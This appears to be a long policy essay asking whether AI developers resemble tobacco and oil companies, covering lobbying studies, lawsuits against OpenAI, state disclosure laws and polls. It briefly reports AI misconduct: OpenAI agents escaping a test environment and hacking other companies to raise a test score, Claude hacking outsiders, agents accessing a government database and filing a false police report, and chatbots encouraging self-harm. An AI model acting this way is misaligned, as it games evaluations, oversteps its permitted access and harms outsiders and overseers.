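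In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR's dependence on Anthropic has evidently not stopped it from disagreeing in public. Its earlier *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company did not adequately support its case in the February 2026 report. However, these examples come from a developer that chose to give critics access. Nobody can count the evaluations that other companies declined to allow, or the criticisms that evaluators softened to keep their access.

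### Twenty-seven patterns in 100 news articles

Influence on public debate is harder to count than payments, because researchers must first decide what qualifies as influence. Birhane and colleagues used earlier research and press reports to list 27 ways companies can capture regulation, meaning bend it to serve themselves instead of the public. They then looked for examples in 100 news articles, 75 of them from Reuters. According to TUN's *Study*, the articles appeared around four events between 2023 and 2025: the negotiations over the European Union's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France.

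The researchers found 249 examples, about two and a half per article. The most common involved attempts to shape public discussion and knowledge, and disputed readings of existing laws on competition, privacy, copyright and labour. Companies and officials most often justified them by arguing that regulation stifles innovation, is red tape, or should be reduced in the national interest.

Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. One of them, Zeerak Talat, told Holyrood that they could not draw a causal link between companies' attempts at capture and citizens' loss of influence (*AI companies adopting playbook of 'Big Tobacco and Big Pharma'*, 2026). The count of 249 has other limits. Reporters at an AI policy summit are bound to write about companies trying to influence that policy, and without a similar count for charities, unions or safety campaigners,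 we can't tell whether 249 is high. The claim that a rule would stifle innovation is also sometimes correct, and news articles rarely show whether a company deliberately exaggerated the harm.

Birhane and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,000 news articles about AI in which no civil society group was among the 25 most quoted people and organisations. Another analysis found that 67% of the *New York Times*'s quotations came from technology companies and 6% from civil society. Reporters have good reason to call developers, who know their products best.

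### What businesses tell regulators

An industry can also overwhelm regulators with technical material that only it can produce or check. Scholars call this information capture. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for it in 2,664 comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI. They used language models to extract citations and classify some of the sources, tested the results by hand, and compared comments of equal length. They estimated the following numbers for a comment of typical length.

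| Commenter | Citations per comment |
|---|---|
| University | 9.6 |
| Civil society group | 9.3 |
| Government body | 8.6 |
| Trade association or coalition | 6.7 |
| Business | 4.0 |
| Individual | 2.5 |

Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did, while businesses mostly cited websites. Information capture would produce the opposite pattern, and Tran and colleagues conclude that comments alone offer little support for the theory.

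The researchers had also expected businesses to cite their own work more than others did, as food companies have done in public health consultations, but found no reliable difference. Thirty-eight commenters accounted for 55% of the self-citations; 13 were civil society groups and ten were businesses. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of it had not yet passed peer review, compared with 38% for universities.

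Tran and colleagues suggest that companies which ask for "evidence-based" policy but supply little evidence may be trying to delay regulation. The citation counts don't establish this. The "business" category includes companies of every kind, from hospital chains to AI developers, and a developer can describe its own system accurately without citing anything. The counts also don't show which comments officials believed, or whether companies made their main arguments in private meetings.

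### Lobbying and elections

People who work on AI policy think private channels matter more. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts about how the industry influences American policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, 13 mentioned advocacy and 10 mentioned influence over academics. These interviews record what informed people believe, and some of the 17 may have been repeating one another.

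Election spending is at least partly public. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes what it considers excessive AI regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour stronger AI safeguards. Developers were funding both sides, though Leading the Future began with several times as much money.

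Warnings about AI have other wealthy backers. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is one of the largest funders of research on catastrophic AI risk. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic. A foundation can influence a field by choosing what to fund, just as a company can, and critics have long complained that Coefficient Giving's grants draw researchers towards studying catastrophe and away from harms that people already suffer. It has much less to gain financially from a particular answer than a company defending its product, but it could have just as much influence on which questions researchers ask.

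The cigarette companies took a common position for forty years, but AI developers have not, and a single company can push both for and against regulation. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, an advocate for AI safety laws, published a list of complaints about Anthropic, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied at length. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the exchange. Amodei pointed out that the company had supported California's AI safety law when this was politically risky, and had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. Calvin pointed to a draft federal bill from Anthropic that would have overridden significant parts of state law.

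Calvin also cited a letter Anthropic sent to Congress after Claude hacked outsiders. The company wrote that the incidents were best understood as the result of a "misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". It later walked back the letter, and Amodei conceded that the company could have handled both the letter and the draft bill better. The letter matters more than most of the spending figures because it concerned the central scientific question about AI risk, and members of Congress had little means of checking the company's explanation.

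## Litigation, disclosure, regulation and public opinion on AI so far

A court can order a company to produce the records behind an explanation like the one in Anthropic's letter, as courts eventually did with the cigarette companies. Courts have seen much less of AI developers' files so far, although the number of suits has grown quickly since 2025. Some states now require developers to disclose certain information even without a trial.

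### Suits over injured users

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, in San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists their claims as wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, which makes a manufacturer pay for injuries from a defective product even if the manufacturer was careful. The parents alleged that OpenAI already blocked requests for copyrighted material, so it could have blocked conversations about self-harm but chose not to. OpenAI replied that its top priority was "making sure ChatGPT doesn't make a hard moment worse", and listed safeguards it hoped to improve.

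Other families followed, and in February 2026 the California courts brought twelve cases together in San Francisco. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves (National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). In August the judge was still deciding which lawyers would lead the plaintiffs' side (MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). In December the families were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible (KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*).

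These cases fit product liability because a known person used a known product and has already suffered an injury. The evidence is also unusually detailed because ChatGPT keeps a record of each conversation, whereas a smoker's lawyers had to reconstruct decades of smoking from memory. Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died, told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions. But nobody can tell from a log what would have happened without the chatbot. Suicide usually has several causes, and researchers have no equivalent of Doll and Hill's 1950 table for chatbots. A jury can still decide that ChatGPT probably contributed to one death, but the verdict would not establish how often that happens.

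OpenAI has a stronger defence when a user attacks somebody else. In a case over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, it argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It made a similar argument on 7 December 2026 about a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, that killed eight people. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT refused the killer's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. OpenAI could use these numbers as evidence that its safeguards often worked, and the plaintiffs could use them as evidence that its systems had repeatedly flagged one person as a possible danger.

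AI developers probably can't use Section 230, the federal law that serves as social media companies' main defence. It protects websites from liability for what their users post, but a chatbot's answers come from the company's own product. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, reports that courts have already rejected this defence for chatbots. Other early rulings settle less. In April 2026 a federal judge let the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself, continue its suit against OpenAI. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* describes a dispute over whether a related case in state court should end this one, not over whether ChatGPT caused the deaths.

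### Eight states against OpenAI

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. It also wants to hold the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. On 14 October, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed their own suits. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found long identical passages in the eight complaints, which the same outside lawyers had worked on. The states are making essentially the same argument, but the eight courts could rule differently.

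The states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public its products were safe when they were harmful. They say that ChatGPT has given dangerous medical advice, fed paranoia and coached people to hurt themselves or others. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent. OpenAI answers that it has built age-specific protections "that many other AI products lack", and that it wants rules for the whole industry rather than for one company.

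These are deception suits, so the states may not have to prove that ChatGPT caused any particular death. The US Justice Department had the same advantage when it accused the cigarette companies of racketeering. The states still have to show that specific statements were misleading, and ChatGPT keeps changing. The Associated Press's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the alleged incidents may date from before August, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, has since reported that some of that version's protections don't work as intended.

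The suits also cover more than harm to users. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. The states cite OpenAI's admissions about the hack, and Iowa makes a separate claim about how OpenAI tests such agents. Some states want courts to restrict self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). That order would be much harder for a state court to supervise than an order to change an advertisement.

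### The Meta settlement

The states were following a method that had just worked against Meta. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* published a series based on internal documents copied by Frances Haugen, a former employee. Dozens of states sued in 2023, accusing Meta of designing Facebook and Instagram to addict children and hiding the harm. In March 2026 courts in New Mexico and California found social media companies liable for harm to minors (Bloomberg Government's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026)). The first trial of the states' federal case opened in Oakland in August, and Meta settled with 47 states eight days later.

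Under the settlement described in Bansal and Hendrix's *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (2026), Meta will pay a guaranteed $12 billion, plus about $5 billion if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar rules. It must also check users' ages, limit teenagers' time on its apps and keep them off at night. A separate agreement with Texas brings the possible total to about $18 billion, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026). The guaranteed payment equals about three weeks of Meta's 2025 revenue, which Ortutay's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) puts at $201 billion.

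Many commentators called Meta's settlement social media's "Big Tobacco" moment. Shahid (2026), in *Meta's Multibillion-Dollar Settlement Left a Lot to Be Desired*, disagrees, partly because teenagers will still get autoplay and a personalised feed unless they or their parents turn these features off. The settlement differs even more from the 1998 tobacco settlement in how it handles documents. The cigarette companies had to post millions of internal pages online. An independent auditor can read Meta's internal documents, but the states will apparently have to keep the auditor's reports confidential. Meta admitted nothing, and settling spared its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, from testifying. Individuals and school districts can continue their own suits, so more files may still become public.

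Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, could find no precedent for the payments tied to competitors, in which a company pays state officials a bounty for imposing rules on its rivals. TikTok then made a similar deal with Alabama, paying $116.2 million at once and promising $183.8 million more if enough other states settle. Meta has a fair reason to want rules on its rivals, since teenagers who reach their limit on Instagram can open TikTok. But the states now have a financial interest in spreading one company's preferred rules. OpenAI's call for industry-wide policies suggests that AI developers may ask for something similar.

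The settlement ended the Oakland trial before the jury could reach a verdict, and it doesn't bind any court hearing a case against an AI developer. As a practical precedent, it shows that Republican and Democratic states can work together for years, and that a very large company may prefer to pay rather than let a trial finish.

### Suing over a catastrophe that has not happened

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX from developing or deploying new AI models. They allege that the companies are violating California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with other people's property, such as computer systems (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

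Lawyers suing the cigarette companies had to uncover private statements to show what the executives knew. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* mostly quotes what AI executives have said in public. Altman said in 2015 that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. The plaintiffs agree with these warnings, writing that "Defendants are not wrong".

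Product liability doesn't suit this kind of claim because the catastrophe hasn't happened yet, so there are no losses for a jury to add up and no event whose cause an expert could trace. The nonprofits therefore want an injunction, a court order to stop, but to sue they must show a present injury of their own. They say they had to divert staff and money from other work to deal with the threat. California's Supreme Court accepted this kind of injury in 2023, in a doctors' association's suit against the insurer Aetna, which supports their argument.

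Persuading a judge to grant the order will probably be harder. The judge would have to decide how likely a catastrophe is, which experts disagree about enormously, and then halt the work of five of the world's largest AI developers. Amodei's 25% is only a personal estimate. According to Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*, lawyers doubted even before the suit that anyone could sue to prevent an AI disaster.

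If courts wait until after a disaster to act, a company that could never pay for the worst outcome has too little financial reason to prevent it. The plaintiffs note that Anthropic, in a filing for its planned sale of shares, warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. This weak incentive is a good argument for regulating the risk in advance, but it doesn't show that a judge should do it.

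Existing law is better suited to smaller incidents. The plaintiffs list several in which they say AI agents acted without human control, including unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. A business hacked by an agent can identify the date of the attack, the culprit and the cost of repairs. Suits by such victims may reveal more about how developers control their agents than a suit over human extinction would.

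### Whether candour is a legal risk

VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, think that AI companies' warnings could backfire in court. A negligent company is liable for the kinds of harm it could have foreseen, and it may owe punitive damages if it knew of a danger and sold the product anyway. If its chief executive has described the danger in speeches, it is easier to prove that the company foresaw the harm and knew of the danger, so they expect company lawyers to press for less candour. Fear of lawsuits apparently also kept BAT from admitting the link between smoking and lung cancer in 1980.

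The opposite argument is that a company which warned people often and worked to reduce the danger was behaving responsibly. This argument is strongest when the warning describes the injury that occurred. A parent who has heard that AI might end civilisation has not been warned that a chatbot may encourage a suicidal child. A warning is also a weak defence against a claim by a stranger whose computers an AI agent has hacked, because that person never agreed to take the risk.

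Speaking openly about a risk also protects a company against a deception suit, but only over that risk. It is hard to argue that OpenAI hid its fears about catastrophe, because Altman has voiced them since 2015. The states instead accuse it of misleading customers about the safety of ChatGPT, which it could have done while being open about catastrophe.

Lawyers sometimes favour disclosure. A company selling shares to the public must disclose serious risks, and investors can sue if it omits them. Anthropic's warning about insurance appeared in such a disclosure. VandeHei and Allen are making a prediction, and no internal document has yet shown an AI developer's lawyers suppressing a warning about catastrophic risk. Meta's researchers did complain about lawyers blocking studies, but those studies were about social media.

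Few files about AI safety have become public. VandeHei and Allen describe how a lawyer might use OpenAI's own records to argue that the company trained on a pirated library, gave it a blander name and then deleted it, but those records concern copyright. In the Tumbler Ridge case, a federal judge refused to keep all of the killer's conversations with ChatGPT sealed and allowed only narrow redactions. The conversations record what the product did, but the tobacco files were so damaging because they revealed what managers knew.

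### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Employees who are free to talk can tell outsiders what managers know long before a court makes company documents public. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox, using leaked documents, that OpenAI had threatened to take departing employees' shares unless they promised not to criticise the company. OpenAI said it had never taken anyone's shares, and it dropped the terms.

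On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports both sides' accounts. OpenAI alleged a "breach of trust", saying an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what OpenAI told staff about the firings had discouraged open disagreement.

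Both accounts could be partly true, because an employee can break a confidentiality rule while passing on something an evaluator ought to know. Outsiders can't judge how serious the breach was without seeing the information, which OpenAI regards as sensitive. Whoever is right, other researchers who aren't sure what the rules allow will probably tell METR less.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, protects some whistleblowers. A developer may not punish an employee who works on serious safety risks for reporting a substantial danger of catastrophe, or a violation of the law, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. Much of the outside scrutiny of AI developers depends on private evaluators such as METR, but they are not on the list of protected recipients,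 so an employee who takes the same concern to one may have no protection under this law.

### What states require developers to disclose

Congress has not passed a general law on AI safety, though Democrats who won control of it in November want to regulate the industry. Three states have already acted. The table draws on The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and, for the Illinois audits, on *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

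| Law | In force from | Main requirements for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar disclosures, with annual independent audits from 2028 |

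A safety framework is a developer's own account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. Publishing one gives outsiders commitments to hold the company to, but the company chooses those commitments. The Illinois audits could matter more than either of the other laws because somebody independent will have to check. Their effect will depend on what the auditors can see and how much of their findings the public can read.

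The laws also leave out much of what the current lawsuits are about. In California, a catastrophic risk means one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. One user's suicide is well below that threshold. A developer must report losing control of a model if somebody dies or is injured. If nobody is injured, it must report a model that deceives the company to escape its controls only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A developer may not have to report a hack like the one in July, which injured nobody. State disclosure rules and product liability cover different harms, and incidents of moderate size can be covered by neither.

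The public won't see most incident reports, because SB 53 exempts them from California's open records law, but from 2027 the state will publish an anonymised annual summary. Developers can redact their published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must explain in general terms what they removed and keep the full version for five years. Keeping the full version could become important in court, because a lawyer suing an AI developer in 2028 will know that the unredacted document should still exist. Cigarette company lawyers, by contrast, planned to ship awkward studies abroad.

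The penalties are small. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, and the rules apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Such a company would probably worry more about bad publicity or a lawsuit. Congress could also override the state laws, as Anthropic's draft bill would partly have done.

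### What Americans think about AI

On smoking and climate, pollsters asked whether people accepted a scientific finding. For many AI risks no such finding exists yet, so they mostly ask how people feel about AI and whether they want rules. Pew Research Center asked Americans in June 2025 whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. Half were more concerned, up from 37% in 2021, and 10% were more excited.

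The parties differ much less on AI than on climate. In 2021, 45% of Republicans and 31% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI. By 2025 the figures were 50% and 51%. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to trust the United States to regulate AI effectively (54% to 36%), but that may only reflect who was president.

Support for regulation is high even when people are told it could slow AI development. In a spring 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, 80% of respondents wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. Among Democrats, 88% chose to keep the rules, as did 79% of Republicans. However, the question combined AI safety with data security, so someone who cared only about the privacy of their data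 would have given the same answer as someone afraid of a catastrophe.

Neither poll can show how many people believe in any particular AI risk. Someone who is "more concerned than excited" may be thinking of jobs, fake videos or human extinction. Both polls came before the hack of July 2026 and the state lawsuits, so opinion may have changed since.

The lack of a party gap on AI could be temporary, since a majority of Republicans accepted human-caused warming in 2001. For now, Republican voters get mixed signals from their leaders. Platformer reported in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) that President Trump has encouraged AI companies to police themselves, though he has been open to more guardrails, and that seven of the eight attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October are Republicans.

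## Whether the tobacco and climate pattern fits AI risk

Critics who compare AI developers with the cigarette companies disagree about what the developers are doing wrong. Some accuse them of playing down AI's dangers to avoid regulation. Others accuse them of exaggerating the dangers, either to distract people from the harm AI already does or to win rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. Many academics reject the comparison because they think experts honestly disagree about a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

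### Calls for more evidence

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that the pattern fits. In the disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and the climate, they write, companies promoted biased science and told the press that there wasn't enough evidence to act. They see a risk of the same thing in calls for "evidence-based" AI policy. They print three statements without names and invite readers to guess the subject of each. One comes from a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco, another from a 1990 paper by Fred Singer against climate action, and the third from a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed a California AI safety bill.

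The tobacco, climate and AI controversies sound alike, but that is weak evidence that AI risk fits the same pattern, because honest scientists and cigarette companies also used the same sentences. The Surgeon General's committee had reviewed 36 studies of smoking and lung cancer by 1965, but nobody had anything comparable on AI catastrophes in 2024.

Casper and colleagues make a better argument, which is that AI companies control much of the evidence about their models' risks. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a search assistant that sometimes threatened its users. The company fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Lawyers also commonly advise companies against writing down dangers, because an opposing lawyer may read the document to a jury. Regulators who wait for this kind of evidence could wait a long time. Developers also employ many of the people who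 understand the models best, whereas cigarette companies never employed most cancer researchers.

Casper and colleagues therefore separate rules about what developers may build from rules about how they work, such as duties to register models, let outsiders test them and report incidents. Thin evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to adopt rules that would produce more evidence. This suggests judging the motives of people who ask for more evidence by whether they support making companies provide it, which is fairer than judging them by their wording. Reynolds and Brown & Williamson would have failed this test, since they kept their own research from the Surgeon General's advisers.

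Casper and colleagues examined a 2024 article by 17 researchers who wanted AI policy to meet a high standard of evidence. The article called for incident reporting and monitoring but gave regulators no particular role in either. Five of the 17, including a vice president at Meta, had company affiliations that the article did not list. A later note said that several authors had unlisted affiliations but did not say what those affiliations were. The article should have disclosed them, though the omission doesn't make its argument wrong.

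### Warnings as a distraction

In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) of AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decision-making, argues that AI developers have reversed the tobacco strategy. Kayser-Bril writes that even the nuclear industry always played down the risk of catastrophe, while AI executives advertise it. In this account, talk of extinction makes present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes look small, and gives the impression that only the companies can control what they have built.

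The evidence is mostly about timing. American and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021 did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI. In March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them observed it. That September, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated a warning that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed, and praised the companies' voluntary rules. A few months later, she pushed to weaken much of the Act.

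ChatGPT's release in November 2022 could also explain why politicians started to worry about more powerful AI in 2023. Kayser-Bril doubts that the executives agreed on a plan and thinks they more likely noticed that the story worked. The warnings also haven't stopped governments from acting on present harms. Eight states sued OpenAI over the safety of ChatGPT in October 2026, a month after Sam Altman backed a call to slow AI development.

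The rules that developers propose are better evidence for this view. In June 2026 Anthropic asked Congress to require independent safety tests. According to Quartz (2026), the tests would cover biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control over AI, and AI that speeds up its own development. They would not cover discrimination or conversations with suicidal teenagers. A developer can sincerely fear a catastrophe and still find it convenient that the proposed tests omit everyday uses of its product.

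A company can also use both tactics at once. Meta and YouTube were accused in court of designing addictive products, and Kayser-Bril notes that their experts gave the traditional answer that the evidence was too weak.

### Warnings that hurt competitors

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture". He argues that the safety rules the company wants "are fixed costs that big labs can absorb" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). A company with one family of models can spread the cost of an audit over enormous sales, while a business with a small custom model can't. Sacks also told CBS News that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

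People who want more regulation share part of this suspicion. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed, but would not let Anthropic and OpenAI design it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that the company asking everyone to slow down was ahead of its competitors and preparing to go public.

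Whether safety rules favour large companies depends on who has to follow them. Anthropic's June proposal applies to a model only if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations *and* its developer earns over $500 million from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research and development. Without the financial condition, the proposal would apply to smaller and smaller companies as computing became cheaper. If a chip performed 400 trillion useful calculations a second and rented for $2 an hour, training at the threshold would take about 7 million chip-hours and cost $14 million, which a well-funded startup could afford. If computing became four times cheaper, the cost would fall to $3.5 million. The financial condition would exempt these smaller companies until they were large.

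Sacks made this objection to a later Anthropic draft that leaked in October, warning that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). The objection is reasonable for a badly drawn threshold. But exempting small developers also has a drawback, because safety advocates worry about small models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards.

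Anthropic's safety arguments also coincide with its commercial interests on other issues. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic did not sign an industry letter defending openly downloadable models, and that Amodei wanted a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation". Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, may spread dangerous abilities and certainly helps competitors. Anthropic says it has never asked for a ban on downloadable models.

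Sacks has an interest too, since startup investors gain from lighter rules. Safety researchers funded by donors already worried about catastrophe are open to the same suspicion. Dismissing every argument from someone with an interest would exclude almost everyone in this dispute.

### Disagreement over events that haven't happened

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Casper and colleagues quote, think it is meaningless to estimate the probability of a disaster from human-level AI because "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions." Doll and Hill could compare people who had lung cancer with people who didn't, but nobody can compare civilisations that built superhuman AI with ones that didn't. On this view, experts would disagree even if industry had paid none of them, because there is too little evidence to settle the question.

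Many computer scientists became wary of grand claims about thinking machines when predictions failed in the 1970s and 1980s, long before today's AI developers existed. Companies can still use honest doubt. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues that new rules should wait until researchers know how much risk AI adds to that of existing computer systems. Casado has a financial interest in the answer, but Narayanan and Kapoor make similar arguments and have no obvious financial interest.

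Researchers can gather evidence about AI risk even without past cases. Climate scientists predicted damage from warming before anyone could measure it, and researchers used the predictions to decide what to look for. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which uses tobacco as one of its historical cases, recommends simulations and deliberate attempts to make models misbehave. These methods have less theory behind them than climate models do. Scientists understand the basic physics of greenhouse gases well, but nobody has an equally reliable theory of how a much more capable AI would behave.

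Small cases of AI models getting out of control have also begun to appear. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked Hugging Face and at least one other company, Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026)). Researchers can count and study such incidents, but people can still disagree about how much they reveal about the risk of extinction.

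### What developers have asked for

A week after that announcement, employees of the leading developers published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI's chief scientist signed it, and the company endorsed the idea in a statement that placed the need for slower progress "at some point in the future" (reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

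The letter is better evidence of sincere worry than a chief executive's speech. More than a thousand employees of competing companies signed it, so it is unlikely to have been one company's publicity campaign, and many of them probably own shares that could lose value in a slowdown. But it asked only for the ability to slow down later, so the signatories gave up very little in July.

In September Amodei went further and called for slower progress now. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives the speed of recent advances as one reason and acknowledges that the company's support for regulation draws accusations of "doomerism" and regulatory capture. On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed that a law should contain five things:

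- compulsory risk assessments
- testing and audits
- outside evaluators working inside the companies
- a waiting period before a new model can help build the next one
- a way for government to control the pace of development

Amodei still opposes a pause, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable". The same day, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also endorsed a British call that day for a global agreement to keep humans in control.

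These executives say their product could escape human control, whereas the cigarette companies' "Frank Statement" said there was no proof that theirs was harmful. So the leading developers are not publicly denying catastrophic risk, but they could still understate how close it is or what their own tests have found.

They have made some sacrifices, though smaller ones than their words might suggest. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. It also promised to wait 14 days before using a new model to improve the next, although it wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. An insincere company would choose a short wait, but a sincere one acting alone might too, because its competitors would keep going. The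 14-day wait therefore doesn't show whether Anthropic is sincere.

### When cigarette and oil companies asked for rules

Philip Morris also came to support regulation, and its files contain some of the reasons. In 1999 it was still fighting the FDA in court over the agency's power to regulate cigarettes. Tan and colleagues found that an internal presentation that year tracked likely regulation worldwide and called it "desirable to work with regulators" on open scientific questions. PR Watch's *Is Philip Morris Driving the FDA Regulation Train?*, a campaign group's account, describes a project the company began that year to obtain FDA regulation on its own terms.

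A public relations consultant told Philip Morris that FDA regulation was a chance to "enhance the Philip Morris corporate image", according to SourceWatch's *Campaign to Achieve FDA Regulation of Tobacco*. The company's own market research found that 63% of the public thought FDA regulation would lead people to believe cigarettes can be safe (UCSF, 2005). Ruth Malone, who studied the company's files, concluded that health advocates should be wary of any bill that suited the world's largest tobacco company.

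These documents support the suspicion that a large company may seek regulation for its own benefit, but not the idea that it must be exaggerating the danger. Philip Morris expected to gain from regulation even though cigarettes were as deadly as the Surgeon General said. Sacks claims both that AI rules would help Anthropic and that the fears are overblown, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other. A self-interested company can also support a rule worth having. Congress gave the FDA power over cigarettes in 2009 with limits that suited the industry, but the agency could still do more than before.

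The oil companies' support for a carbon tax raises a different doubt, because a company risks little by supporting a law it doesn't expect to pass. ExxonMobil began publicly backing a carbon tax in 2017, and the American Petroleum Institute followed in 2021, after years of industry lobbying against actual proposals (Gizmodo). In May 2021, an undercover reporter for Unearthed, Greenpeace's investigative unit, recorded the Exxon lobbyist Keith McCoy calling the company's support an "advocacy tool" and saying that nobody was going to propose a tax on all Americans.

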